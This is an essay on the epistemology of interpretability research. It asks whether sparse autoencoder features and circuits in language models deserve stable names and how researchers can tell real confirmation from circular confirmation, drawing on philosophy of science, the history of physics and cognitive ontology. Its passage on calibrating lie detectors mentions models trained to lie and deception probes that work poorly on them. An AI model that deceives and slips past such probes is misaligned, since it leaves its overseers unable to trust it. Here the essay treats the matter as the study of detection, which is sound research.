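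The GPT-2 result is of limited use for naming because, by the paper's measure, the unstable features occupied about 60% as many dimensions as the whole activation space. A region that large can't be given a label like "plural nouns", so researchers would first have to divide it into smaller subspaces that also recur.

In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found a group of SAE features in GPT-2 that together represented the days of the week as a circle. Suppose one SAE covers such a circle with three directions, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another uses 60°, 180° and 300°. Each can describe every point on the circle by combining two neighbouring directions. But the closest directions in the two SAEs are 60° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5. If features needed a similarity of at least 0.7 to count as shared, the SAEs would share none, even though they describe the same circle.

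Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that such shapes, which they call manifolds, should be basic units of interpretability alongside directions. They found manifolds for dates, temperatures, ages and colours in Llama-3.1-8B. Pictures of these manifolds are weak evidence on their own, because the researchers chose texts that varied mainly in one property, which would make the points more likely to form a curve. The interventions are better evidence, because the model's output changed smoothly when the researchers moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples towards the centre of the "Thursday" examples.

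On this account, a label for one of the directions, such as "midweek", describes one part of the circle, which another SAE would divide differently. Amplifying that direction also pushes the activation off the circle, which may explain why steering with single features often works badly. Bhalla and colleagues describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope, since real activations may not satisfy the mathematical definition.

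### More than one circuit

The word "circuit" has a similar problem. Suppose two heads in the toy model each copy the plural information from "keys" to "cabinet", and either is enough to produce "are". One researcher keeps the first head, switches off the second and finds that the model still produces "are". Another does the reverse and gets the same result. Each has found a different set of components that reproduces the behaviour, and each may call that set "the agreement circuit".

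Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of ambiguity in networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. This shows that reproducing a behaviour isn't enough to rule out alternative circuits. It doesn't show how many alternatives there are to a published circuit such as the one for John and Mary, because nobody can list all the candidates in a large language model. Joshi and colleagues make a corresponding point about removing circuits. If switching off a circuit changes the behaviour, this establishes the effect of that intervention, but not that the behaviour has a unique location in the network.

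It may be better to name the algorithm than the components, because the algorithm may be more stable. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the heads implementing it changed. "Subject–verb agreement circuit" could then refer to a way of doing the task, with a separate list of components for each model. Naming the algorithm helps less when more than one algorithm fits a network, as in the networks Méloux and colleagues studied.

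### What happened to "face cells"

Neuroscientists also had to change their unit of explanation. Around 1970, some proposed that single neurons, called "gnostic cells" or "face cells", could explain how the brain recognises objects and faces. According to Hu and colleagues, later work on population codes shifted the explanation from single neurons to patterns of activity across many neurons. In one study of the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read out task information after excluding every neuron individually selective for it. Other researchers then asked how such patterns change over time and how later brain areas use them.

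The original observations still hold. Some neurons do respond selectively to faces, and experiments that stimulated or silenced face-selective areas confirmed that these areas affect face perception. But the explanation changed. In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao reported that a face cell in macaques responds to a face's position along one axis in a space of possible faces. Very different faces can share a position on that axis, so it takes many cells to identify one face.

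Neuroscientists still use the name "face cell", now mainly to describe what makes the neuron respond, but "gnostic cell" is mostly a historical term. This is probably because "gnostic", from the Greek for knowing, included the explanation that people gave up. By the same reasoning, a label such as "active on plural nouns" should be easier to keep when the unit changes than "plural-noun concept".

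### What to do with the name

One option is to tie the name to its instrument. Leask and colleagues call an SAE's items "latents" and distinguish them from features of the data. A statement about latent 4312 then stays true regardless of what another SAE contains, but it gives little information about the model. If "4312" means only an item in one dictionary, its inactivity on "keys" is just a fact about that item, and nobody has a reason to correct it.

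Researchers can also name a family of features or a subspace. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which hypotheses the available evidence can't distinguish, which in the weekday example are all the ways of dividing the circle. Both SAEs would support the name "weekday plane". But researchers need several training runs and a similarity threshold to find what recurs, and a subspace can contain several unrelated concepts.

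The least disruptive choice is to keep the term "feature" and treat it as a convenience. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activations, and Williams and colleagues question whether a single true division exists. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. This defence works only if the purpose is stated, because a feature with gaps may be fine for exploring a model but unacceptable for detecting deception. If one SAE indicates that a model represents guilt in some episode and another indicates that it doesn't, calling both useful doesn't settle whether it does.

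It makes sense to drop the name of a feature that appears in only one run, has little effect and belongs to no recurring group, but the evidence doesn't support dropping the general term "feature". About half of the features in the GPT-2 experiment recurred almost every time, and Peng and colleagues' results suggest that many also recur when the dictionary size changes.

Researchers can therefore reasonably use recurrence to choose among these options, provided that they also check for gaps. A feature that recurs across runs can have a name that refers to the model. A feature found in only one run should keep the name of its SAE, and features that recur only as a group should share a name. For circuits, even changing "the circuit for subject–verb agreement" to "a circuit" would help, because "the" implies that no other components can do the job.

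## Telling progress from circular confirmation

A feature that recurs across SAE training runs is more likely to belong to the model and not just to one SAE. But the runs all used the same method, which may itself explain why they found the same kind of thing. The same doubt applies to high label scores and accurate probes. If researchers keep adjusting a name to fit an instrument and the instrument to fit the name, the two will eventually match even if both are wrong.

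As an argument, the charge looks like this:

1. Researchers trust an instrument because its readings fit the concept. They trust a "deception" probe because it scores high on texts they already consider deceptive.
2. They trust the concept because the instrument supports it. The probe's success is their evidence that the model represents deception.
3. They have no other access to the thing they have named.
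4. So the agreement between concept and instrument proves nothing.

This objection is the coordination problem again. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang describes the problem as the dead end that prompted his book on the history of temperature.

Premise 1 is mostly true of new instruments and becomes less true as people learn how an instrument works. Biologists first trusted electron microscopes because the images matched those from light microscopes, but they could also rely on a well-supported theory of how electrons behave. Researchers know exactly how a probe calculates its score, but this helps them less, because they can't tell from the calculation what property the score tracks.

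Premise 2 holds only if the instrument could have given readings that counted against the concept. Premise 3 is false for neural networks, because researchers can change activations, compare them with the model's behaviour, and train networks on tasks where they know the answer. These methods all rely on assumptions, but not all on the same ones.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if all the premises were true, because agreement is worthless only if it was bound to happen.

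### Whether the data could have gone against the name

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour proposed a rule for when a theory can help to test one of its own parts, now known as the bootstrap condition. As Christensen (1983), in *Glymour on Evidential Relevance*, summarises it, evidence confirms a hypothesis relative to a theory if:

- the evidence and the hypothesis are together consistent with the theory;
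- the theory allows us to calculate, from the evidence, a value for everything the hypothesis mentions;
- those values fit the hypothesis;
- other possible evidence, put through the same calculations, would have given values that conflict with the hypothesis.

The last requirement rules out circular tests. Glymour's example is Kepler's third law. T²/d³ is the same for every planet, where T is the time the planet takes to orbit the sun and d is its average distance from the sun. With T in years and d in multiples of the earth's distance, the value for the earth is 1.

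Mars takes 1.88 years to orbit the Sun. Suppose an astronomer hasn't measured its distance from the Sun and calculates it from Kepler's third law, which gives 1.52 times Earth's distance. The astronomer then "checks" the law by dividing 1.88² by 1.52³ and gets 1, as would have happened with any other period. The same division is a real test if the figure of 1.52 comes from observations of Mars's position, because the observations could have given a distance of 1.3 or 1.7, and the result would then have been 1.6 or 0.7.

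Whether a test can fail may also depend on the theory used to interpret the evidence. In *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian*, Rosenkrantz explains Glymour's example of the hypothesis that planets further from the centre take longer to go round. Under Copernicus's theory, astronomers could calculate the relative sizes of the orbits from the planets' positions in the sky, so they could have found a distant planet with a short period. Under Ptolemy's theory, they couldn't calculate the sizes, so they ordered the planets by assuming the hypothesis, and the resulting order was no evidence for it.

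A researcher could test the label "plural nouns" for the toy model's item 4312 by looking at the words on which the item is active and finding a sense in which each is plural. "Team" would count because a team has several members, and "sand" because it has many grains. The label can't fail this test, but it can fail if someone else decides which words are plural before seeing the activations. Both tests rely on the SAE's readings, which Glymour's condition allows because using them doesn't determine in advance which words will get high readings.

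Christensen showed that Glymour's formal version also allows bad tests. Kepler's laws imply that if Mars obeys the first two laws, Jupiter's value of T²/d³ is the same as Mars's. They also imply that if Mars disobeys those laws, Jupiter's value is twice as large. This second rule follows trivially, because according to the theory Mars never disobeys. With these two rules, observations of Mars alone could have supported or contradicted the third law, so they would count as a test of it even though nobody had looked at Jupiter.

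Glymour, in *Revisions of Bootstrap Testing*, accepted that the counterexamples defeated the formal version and tried to repair it. Christensen (1990), in *The irrelevance of bootstrapping*, argued that the repair fails completely and that similar repairs would too.

Researchers can still use the informal idea if they make it a little stricter and require that the test could have failed because the name was wrong. The mere possibility of a different result isn't enough. For example, a bug that scrambled the test passages would lower a label's score, but that possibility doesn't make the score a test of the label.

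### How much a passed test is worth

Glymour's condition gives a yes-or-no answer, but tests that could have failed still differ in how much they prove. Rosenkrantz restates the condition in terms of probability. Evidence e supports a hypothesis h, given a background theory T, if

P(e | h, T) > P(e | T)

The evidence has to be more likely if the hypothesis is true than on the background theory alone. On this view, a demanding test is one that a false hypothesis would probably fail.

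The likelihood ratio measures how demanding a test is. For a test of feature labels, it is

likelihood ratio = share of real features that pass ÷ share of control features that pass

Suppose the real features come from a trained model and the controls from a model with random parameters. If 80% of the real features and 75% of the controls pass, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.80 / 0.75 ≈ 1.07. A researcher who initially thought a feature was equally likely to be real or a control should raise the probability that it is real from 50% to 1.07 / 2.07, or about 52%, after it passes. The test therefore provides almost no evidence that the feature is real, even though 80% of real features pass.

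This table compares it with two other invented tests that real features pass equally often.

| Real features that pass | Control features that pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a passing feature is real, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 1.07 | 52% |
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% |
| 80% | 5% | 16 | 94% |

Repeating a weak test is an inefficient way to get strong evidence. Ten independent passes at 1.07 each would slightly less than double the odds, and it would take 43 to match one pass of the test in the last row. Repeated runs of one pipeline also aren't independent, since a feature that passes for a bad reason will probably pass again for the same reason.

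The ratio of 1.07 is also uncertain. If the researcher tested only 100 features of each kind, the difference of five percentage points would be smaller than its standard error of about six points, so the test might not distinguish the two kinds.

The ratio depends on which controls the researcher chooses. Features from a random network can help test whether the trained model learned something, but not whether a "truth" probe detects common opinion rather than truth.

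### Checking an instrument with a known signal

The sociologist Harry Collins doubts that scientists can always check independently whether an instrument works. They accept a result if it came from a good instrument, and they consider an instrument good if it gives correct results. When they don't yet know the correct result, they can't judge either the result or the instrument without first judging the other. Collins calls this the experimenters' regress. He thinks scientists resolve it through negotiation, which depends partly on their careers and interests, rather than by a formal criterion.

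Collins's main example is the search for gravitational waves. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large metal bars, but six other experiments found nothing. Whether Weber's detector or the others were working properly depended on whether there were waves to detect.

Allan Franklin replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* that physicists had good reasons to side with Weber's critics. The critics put sound pulses of known energy into their detectors and could detect them with their own method of analysis, but neither they nor Weber could detect such pulses with Weber's method. The critics also exchanged data and programs, and they still found no waves when they applied Weber's preferred method to their own data. Weber's results had other problems. A programming error produced false matches between two detectors, and Weber reported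 matches between recordings made four hours apart. According to Nautilus, physicists had reached a consensus against Weber's claim by 1975.

Collins answers that the calibration didn't have to settle the dispute, because one can question whether an artificial pulse is enough like a gravitational wave. Weber could have held out longer by rejecting the comparison. Collins claims only that the critics still had to make a judgement after the calibration, not that they were irrational.

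Franklin, in *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, considers the case unusual because in most experiments physicists have little reason to doubt that the substitute signal is adequate. However, calibration and measurement can be hard to separate even in established physics. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* describes how they are intertwined at the collider, but doesn't accept that this makes the regress unavoidable.

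Franklin explains better than Collins why physicists rejected Weber's results. A detector that missed pulses of known energy would be unlikely to pick up much fainter waves. But Collins is right that calibration always depends on the test signal resembling the real one, and for neural networks that resemblance is often the weakest part of the calibration.

Researchers usually calibrate a lie detector by telling a model to lie, so that they know when the lies occur. But an instructed lie may not resemble one that the model tells for its own reasons. Cooney's activation probes, for example, did much worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie. A probe that fails on instructed lies is probably a poor lie detector, but how much success proves depends on how similar the two kinds of lie are.

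Physicists did detect gravitational waves in 2015, using a different kind of detector. Weber had been right that the waves existed, but the detection didn't support his earlier readings. Similarly, a model might represent deception even if a particular "deception" probe detects something else.

### Agreement between instruments

When no calibration signal is good enough, agreement between instruments can help. The philosopher Ian Hacking gives the example of dense bodies, a pattern of small dots that biologists see in cells. The same pattern appears in ordinary, fluorescence, electron and several other kinds of microscope. These microscopes rely on different physical processes and have different defects, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern.

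Biologists need a theory of light to know that the microscopes are different, so one could object that the argument again depends on theory. But that theory is about microscopes, not dense bodies, and it doesn't imply that any dots will appear.

Isaac gives an example closer to neural networks. In the nineteenth century, researchers had people match coloured lights to work out how sensitive the eye's receptors are to different colours. Much later, others measured how strongly nerve cells in animal retinas fired in response to light of a single wavelength. The results were very similar. One method relied on people's behaviour and the other on activity inside the eye, so a mistake in how people described colours couldn't have affected both.

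Two SAEs trained on the same activations are not very independent, so agreement between them is weak evidence for a feature's name. Better evidence is agreement between an SAE feature and the model's behaviour, or between a feature and an intervention found without using the SAE.

### N-rays and phrenology

Many people can agree about something that doesn't exist if they share a source of error. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which supposedly made a faint spark or a dimly glowing screen slightly brighter. MIT Libraries (2011) counts nearly 300 articles on N-rays published by 1906. Some physicists couldn't detect them, but many others reported success. Observers had to judge tiny changes in brightness by eye, and they usually knew what they were supposed to see.

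The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904. In one experiment, a prism was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. APS's *September 1904* describes how Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and Blondlot kept reporting the same pattern. According to The Skeptic's *The Blondlot Bombshell*, Wood also replaced a steel file that supposedly emitted the rays with a piece of wood, which wasn't supposed to emit them, and the experiment still "worked".

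Blondlot also had photographs. But in a letter to *Nature*, reprinted in Kook Science's *N ray*, Wood pointed out that the experimenter knew which side of the plate should be brighter and might unconsciously expose it a fraction of a second longer. The photographs could therefore still reflect the experimenter's expectations. After Wood's visit, supporters argued that some people's eyes weren't sensitive enough to see the rays. This made the claim almost impossible to test, because any failure to see the rays could be blamed on the observer's eyes.

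Wood's method works well for neural networks. The random-network controls are one version of it. A researcher can also secretly replace a feature's passages with another feature's. If the pipeline still produces an equally confident label with an equally good score, the score doesn't depend on the feature.

But a bad concept can pass such controls. In 2010 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack imagined that brain scanners had been invented in the 1860s, when phrenology was still influential. Phrenologists divided the mind into faculties such as benevolence, secretiveness and acquisitiveness, and assigned each a place in the brain. With a scanner, they could have designed tasks to engage each faculty, and they would almost certainly have found regions that became active. Other laboratories could have repeated the results, and people with more "acquisitiveness" might have shown more activity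 in the expected region.

Unlike N-rays, these findings would have been real. If a phrenologist had secretly removed the task, the activity would have disappeared. A task about acquiring things involves attention, memory and expecting a reward, so it makes some regions more active than others whether or not the brain has a faculty of acquisitiveness. The experiment could have failed to find any active region, but not because the list of faculties was wrong.

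The phrenologists would have had to test a rival list to discover their mistake. If "acquisitiveness" regions had responded as strongly to winning a game as to acquiring property, and "expecting a reward" had predicted their activity in both cases, that would have been evidence for naming them "expecting a reward" instead. Similarly, an accurate "deception" probe shows that something inside the model differs between the two sets of training texts. Researchers need to test other descriptions of that difference before concluding that it is deception.

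### Correcting the starting point

Chang's two kinds of progress, self-correction and enrichment, appear only over a series of revisions. Electron microscopes are an example of enrichment. Once their images had matched those from light microscopes for objects that both could show, biologists used electron microscopes to study much smaller objects.

A name can stay in use after its original meaning has been abandoned. "Atom" originally meant something indivisible, and physicists kept the word after they had learned to split atoms. Chang counts this as epistemic iteration, which he applies to categories as well as instruments.

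Work on SAEs contains a small example of self-correction. Researchers often judge an SAE by how much of the variation in a model's activations it reproduces, and rank its features by how much damage removing each one does. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that both measures can be badly misleading. In several models, a few abnormally large activations put nearly all the variation along a single direction. An SAE can then score very well on the first measure just by reproducing that direction, even if it reproduces the others poorly. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation in all other directions.

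In GPT-2, the features whose removal did the most damage were less likely than randomly chosen features to have a match in another training run. About 47 of the 50 most damaging had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Different sets of features combined to form the dominant direction in different runs.

Delisle and Tan removed this direction from the activations before training and added it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Leaving the features aligned with that direction out of the ranking had the same effect without any retraining, so this rise is only limited evidence of progress. Replacing the original activations with the new SAEs' output also degraded the model's predictions by up to 44% less than using the original SAEs' output did. This is better evidence of progress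 because nothing about the ranking guaranteed it.

The correction fixed a misleading measure of importance but left most of the instability described earlier. Across whole dictionaries, only 44% to 68% of features recurred, with or without the correction.

Chang admits that someone who knows the idea of epistemic iteration may start to see it everywhere. Epistemic iteration is also vaguer than mathematical iteration, which uses the same procedure to get from each estimate to the next. Scientists have no such procedure for getting from a thermoscope to a thermometer. Almost any sequence of revisions looks like iteration afterwards, so calling a sequence iteration isn't evidence of progress.

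Some sequences also never reach their goal. Chang's example is alchemy, which produced useful discoveries but never a way to make gold. When this happens, the sensible response is to choose a new starting point.

### Iteration that wanders

Revisions can continue for decades without clearly converging, as they have in psychiatric diagnosis. Psychiatrists in the United States classify mental disorders with the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM) and have revised its categories repeatedly. *An historical framework for psychiatric nosology* (Kendler, 2009) proposes epistemic iteration as a way to make these revisions cumulative. Kendler argues that if every edition improves on the last, the classification will eventually reflect the reality of mental illness, wherever it started.

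This is too optimistic, because a classification can improve with every revision and still never become correct. If its accuracy rises by 10 percentage points, then by 5, then by 2.5, and so on, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Revisions can also lead to a classification that no small change would improve, although a very different one would be better. Kendler partly concedes this, noting in a footnote that iteration won't help if the present system is radically wrong.

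Chang answers the worry about getting stuck by arguing that a stable classification is worth having even if it isn't the best one, and that there may be several good ways to classify the same things. This is a reasonable answer for practical classifications, but accepting it means giving up the claim that stability shows the categories are right.

Kendler's history of the symptoms used to diagnose schizophrenia shows how much their selection can depend on chance. In the 1930s, psychiatrists in Heidelberg emphasised certain hallucinations, such as voices commenting on what the patient is doing. One of them, Willy Mayer-Gross, fled the Nazis and taught this approach in Britain. It influenced John Wing, who included the symptoms in a standard interview. The American psychiatrist Robert Spitzer was impressed that different interviewers could assess them consistently, and put them into criteria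 that the DSM's third edition adopted. This consistency showed that interviewers could recognise the same symptoms, but it was not evidence that the symptoms marked out a single illness.

Kendler also imagines rewinding history 10,000 years and rerunning it a thousand times. Chemists would almost certainly arrive at the periodic table each time, and doctors would often identify insulin-dependent diabetes. It is much less clear how often psychiatrists would arrive at schizophrenia or narcissistic personality disorder.

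Retraining an SAE from different random initial values partly tests whether researchers would find the same features if they started over. Features that reappear depend less on chance. But every run still starts with the researchers' decision to use an SAE. A fuller test would have separate teams choose their own methods and concepts without seeing each other's work.

Iteration also requires some agreement about what counts as an improvement. Kendler expects psychiatry to go through "wobbly iterations", because psychiatrists disagree about how much weight to give symptoms, genetics, brain scans and responses to treatment. Small shifts in emphasis would slow progress without stopping it. But if each new edition of the diagnostic manual reflected whichever group had gained control, the classification could swing back and forth indefinitely.

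Outside evidence has given the DSM's categories little support. Psychiatrists planning the fifth edition acknowledged that nobody had found a laboratory marker specific to any of the DSM's syndromes, and that many patients met the criteria for several disorders at once. In 2022 Kendler defended an instrumentalist view of the DSM, which treats its categories as useful tools that need not describe hidden causes. Psychiatry at the Margins' *Antirealism Will Not Save the DSM From Empirical Inadequacy* argues that this view doesn't justify the categories if they also fit the observable evidence badly.

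Feature labels could similarly keep changing without improving. If one team judges its labels by fuzzing, the next by steering and a third by how plausible they sound to readers, each can report an improvement over the last. To find out whether the labels are getting better overall, someone has to apply all three tests to all three sets of labels.

### Language models that grade labels

The standard labelling pipeline is close to circular because, as Kim and colleagues pointed out, the models that write and grade the labels may share a bias. Separately, a scorer may be able to answer correctly without using the label.

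In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found this problem in Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests, where the scorer judges marked words. The passages that activate the feature are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation. It falls on the ninth token 91.3% of the time, so that token is nearly always marked. In passages that don't activate the feature, the pipeline chooses which tokens to mark by a different method and almost never marks the ninth.

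Chen tried a rule that ignores both the label and the words and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Across 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 features, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that had read the labels averaged 0.838. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on active passages and the accuracy on inactive passages, so guessing gives 0.5.

Neuronpedia doesn't store which words were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, partly by inferring which version was used. If the marks in inactive passages were placed completely at random, the rule's accuracy would drop to 0.880, and it would beat the language models in only about half of the runs. But a rule that just counts the marks, regardless of their position, still scored 0.969.

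The results don't show that the language models used these shortcuts. In the few cases where the ninth-token rule was wrong, the models rarely made the same mistake. But a high score on this data can't show that a scorer used the label, since a rule with no access to the label scores higher. Chen also trained a small scoring model on the stored passages, and a version trained without labels reached 83% of its score.

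Chen proposes counting a score as evidence for a label only if the scorer outperforms, on the same passages, every simple rule that ignores the label, and loses that advantage when given shuffled labels. This puts Glymour's requirement into practice by checking that a wrong label would have led to a worse result.

Some labels do provide information by this standard. Chen cut passages from web text at random points, so that the strongest activation could be anywhere in the passage. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, then predicted the activation at each token from the feature's label. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations across 49 features, but only 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. For an open model with 8 billion parameters, the average correlations were 0.194 and 0.019.

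Using different model families to write and grade labels reduces one source of circularity, since the grader is less likely to prefer a label just because it would have written the same one. But it doesn't help with shortcuts in the data. Gemini and Llama models both scored below the ninth-token rule on Neuronpedia's passages.

An older benchmark from OpenAI has the same weakness. GPT-4 wrote labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL and then used them to predict the neurons' activity. In the 400 neurons Chen sampled, its predictions had a correlation of 0.160 with the real activity. The benchmark's files list the passages with the strongest activity first, and a rule that predicted activity in the first five passages scored 0.227. Chen chose this rule after looking at the data, so its score is somewhat inflated. Jev made better predictions than GPT-4 from the same labels, but its advantage was much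 larger for identifying active passages than for identifying the active words within them.

To measure how much a grader favours its own family, researchers can have two families each write labels for the same features and grade both sets. These scores are invented:

| | Graded by family A | Graded by family B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels written by family A | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Labels written by family B | 0.74 | 0.84 |
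| Shuffled labels | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Each family scores its own labels about 0.10 higher than the other family does. When the families grade each other, labels score about 0.75, only 0.05 above shuffled labels. A team that used only family A would have reported 0.85 and could easily have concluded that A writes much better labels than B.

Even if neither family of language models favoured itself, both might share a bias because they were trained on much of the same text. Both might choose a familiar human concept over an odd but more accurate description. Checking the labels against interventions, or against activations the researchers planted themselves, is less likely to repeat the same bias than adding a third language model.

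### Questions to ask

These questions help to distinguish a name that is improving from one that researchers are only confirming:

- What result would have counted against the name, and did the researchers decide this before they saw the data?
- How often does a wrong name pass the same test?
- Do the readings change when someone secretly removes the named thing or shuffles the labels?
- Can the instrument detect a planted example, and how closely does that example resemble the real cases?
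- Do the instruments that agree share training data, test passages or a grader?
- Has anyone given a rival name the same test?
- Have later results corrected the name or the instrument, and does the corrected version work on cases that played no part in the correction?

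## Where replacement categories should come from

A researcher who rejects a name often needs a better category to replace it, and the failed name may not help in finding one. For example, even if phrenologists had had brain scanners, they could not have tested "expecting a reward" as an alternative to "acquisitiveness" until someone thought of that alternative.

New categories can come from patterns in the data, from the tasks a system performs, or from what people need the categories for. For about two decades, neuroscientists have debated which of these sources to use for a "cognitive ontology", the list of mental functions, such as memory and attention, that researchers assume in their theories of the mind.

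### Brain regions and mental functions

The list is hard to check against the brain because one region can be active during several mental functions, and one function can involve different regions. *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (Poldrack and Yarkoni, 2016) cites studies in which the anterior insula was active during pain, sustained attention, error monitoring and the processing of speech sounds. Memorising a list of words and recalling a childhood event both count as remembering, but *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* (Francken, Slors and Craver, 2022) cites evidence that they activate partly different brain regions.

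This makes it risky to infer a mental function from brain activity, a practice neuroscientists call reverse inference. As with tests of feature labels, it matters how often the result occurs when the named thing is absent. If a region is active in 80% of tasks that use working memory but also in 70% of all other tasks, its activity is very weak evidence of working memory.

A single experiment can't supply the figure for "all other tasks", so Russell Poldrack and others began pooling thousands of experiments. Neurosynth, a database from 2011, automatically extracts terms and the locations of brain activity from published papers. By 2016 it covered more than 10,000 studies. An analysis of the database found that nearly every kind of task activates the anterior insula, but that its activity is most closely associated with switching tasks and holding back responses.

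Poldrack's group also trained classifiers on some people's brain scans and tested them on other people's. In 2009 a classifier identified with over 80% accuracy which of eight tasks a person was doing. In 2013 another scored over 50% on 26 task comparisons, where random guessing would score about 4%. It often confused similar tasks from different studies, which suggests it had detected something the tasks share.

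To predict mental processes instead of tasks, researchers first had to list the processes each task involves. Accurate predictions then show that the brain data fit their list, but another list might fit just as well. The same limit applies to *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, which uses scans from 837 people in 30 studies but takes the categories it predicts from an existing vocabulary of task concepts.

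### Which control functions imaging can tell apart

In 2010 Lenartowicz, Kalar, Congdon and Poldrack used brain data to test entries on the list. They studied cognitive control, roughly the ability to direct one's thoughts and actions towards a goal. Figdor (2011), in *Semantics and Metaphysics in Informatics*, describes their method:

1. They started from an automated search of medical papers for terms that often appear together with "cognitive control".
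2. They chose four of the terms as possible components of it: "response selection", "response inhibition", "working memory" and "task/set switching".
3. They collected the patterns of brain activity reported in imaging studies of each component.
4. They tested whether the pattern alone could predict which term a study had used.

The pattern for "response selection" was distinctive, and the patterns for the other terms were less so. Lenartowicz and colleagues concluded that response selection is probably a real process, while functions that imaging can't distinguish may exist only in the minds of cognitive scientists.

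Figdor considers the method useful but rejects this conclusion. If brain activity doesn't predict a term, it is more likely that researchers have used the term for tasks with too little in common. Brain activity did predict "response selection" well, but that may be because its tasks happen to be alike, or because the sample was small. Even the name of a single task can cover several procedures. Figdor therefore wants researchers to standardise the names of tasks before they decide which mental functions exist.

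Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake with a probe that fails to separate "deception" from "role-play". The model may not represent the difference, or half of the "deception" examples may be role-play. It makes sense to sort the examples again before withdrawing either name.

### Objections to starting from the brain

Michael Anderson proposed a more radical programme in 2014, in which neuroscientists would derive new categories from patterns of brain activity across many tasks. Such analyses use dimension reduction, which summarises many measurements with a few numbers. McCaffrey and Machery (2016), in *The reification objection to bottom-up cognitive ontology revision*, reply that the programme reifies these summaries, meaning that it treats them as if they were real parts of the mind.

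Suppose an analysis summarises the brain activity in one task as (3, 1) and in another as (1, 3). Replacing each pair with its sum and difference gives (4, 2) and (4, −2), which contain exactly the same information. In terms of the original numbers, both tasks use the same two functions in different amounts, but in terms of the sum and difference, they share one function equally and differ only in the other. Both descriptions fit the data perfectly, so the data can't determine which pair of numbers should be named.

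Francken and colleagues have a broader objection. They argue that anyone who wants to base the list on brain mechanisms has to solve three problems together:

- **Operationalization.** Researchers have to know which tasks engage a function. In the stop-signal task, people press a key unless a signal tells them to stop. In the Simon task, they may have to press a button on the left when something appears on the right. Both supposedly measure response inhibition, but the Simon task may instead measure how people choose between responses.
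- **Abstraction.** One could check whether the two tasks use the same brain mechanism, but no two mechanisms are identical in every detail. Lodestones, ceramic magnets and electromagnets all attract iron, but they become magnetic in different ways. Whether they are one kind of thing or three depends on how much detail matters.
- **Boundaries.** Researchers also have to decide what belongs to the mechanism. An electromagnet doesn't work without power, but its power source could count either as part of the magnet or as a background condition.

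To decide which details and parts of a mechanism matter, researchers need to know what function it is supposed to explain. But they use tasks to identify functions, which returns them to the first problem. Francken and colleagues call this the "cycle of kinds".

They don't think the cycle is vicious, because researchers can return to a different question from the one they started with. For example, some evidence suggested that the brain uses predictions to suppress the expected parts of an image, while other evidence suggested that it uses them to sharpen those parts. A loose description would make these the same mechanism. A later experiment used sounds to create expectations about visual patterns, and its results favour sharpening, at least for now. By then the question was much narrower than whether the brain uses predictions.

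The argument shows that brain data can't determine the list alone, which Poldrack and Yarkoni also accept, but the data can still have plenty of influence. They imagine one psychological model that explains 92% of the variation in some behaviour with a single parameter, and another that explains 93% with eight. Normally the simpler model would be better, but they would probably prefer the second if each of its eight parameters corresponded to a clear biological variable. They know of no general rule for telling whether a concept such as working memory has outlived its usefulness or merely lacks a good replacement.

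All three problems arise in the toy model. "The keys are" and "Ann and Bob are" both need a plural verb, but they may not test the same ability. Two attention heads that copy plural information from different layers could count as one type or two. A head that only marks where each word is could count as part of the agreement circuit or as background to it. Researchers can intervene on networks much more freely than on brains, so each answer is easier to test. But they still have to choose what counts as the same ability.

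### Starting from tasks

The main alternative is to group tasks first and name mental functions afterwards. *How to build a cognitive ontology* sets out a procedure with five steps:

1. Collect the tasks that researchers use to study a concept.
2. Group the tasks several times, using a different criterion each time, such as their history in the literature, the brain activity they produce or experts' opinions of how similar they are.
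3. Give each criterion a weight that suits the purpose, and combine the groupings into one.
4. Test the result in its intended use.
5. Name the groups.

The paper applies this to five working-memory tasks in a hypothetical example. Grouping the tasks by history gives three groups, and by expert opinion, two. The final version has two groups, "working memory maintenance" and "working memory manipulation". This distinction is sensible because repeating a list of digits only requires people to remember them, while other tasks require them to keep updating what they remember.

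The procedure has two weaknesses. The paper leaves how to set the weights to future research, and someone who adjusts them after seeing the groups can get almost any result they prefer. Also, the first step collects tasks from papers about "working memory", so the old category determines which tasks are considered. A very similar task that researchers have always classified as "attention" would be left out.

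There may also be too few tasks. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* says the Cognitive Atlas, an online database that links mental concepts to experimental tasks, contains more than 800 concepts and 700 tasks. Since there are fewer tasks than concepts, each concept can't have its own task, and researchers would have to distinguish many concepts by combinations of tasks.

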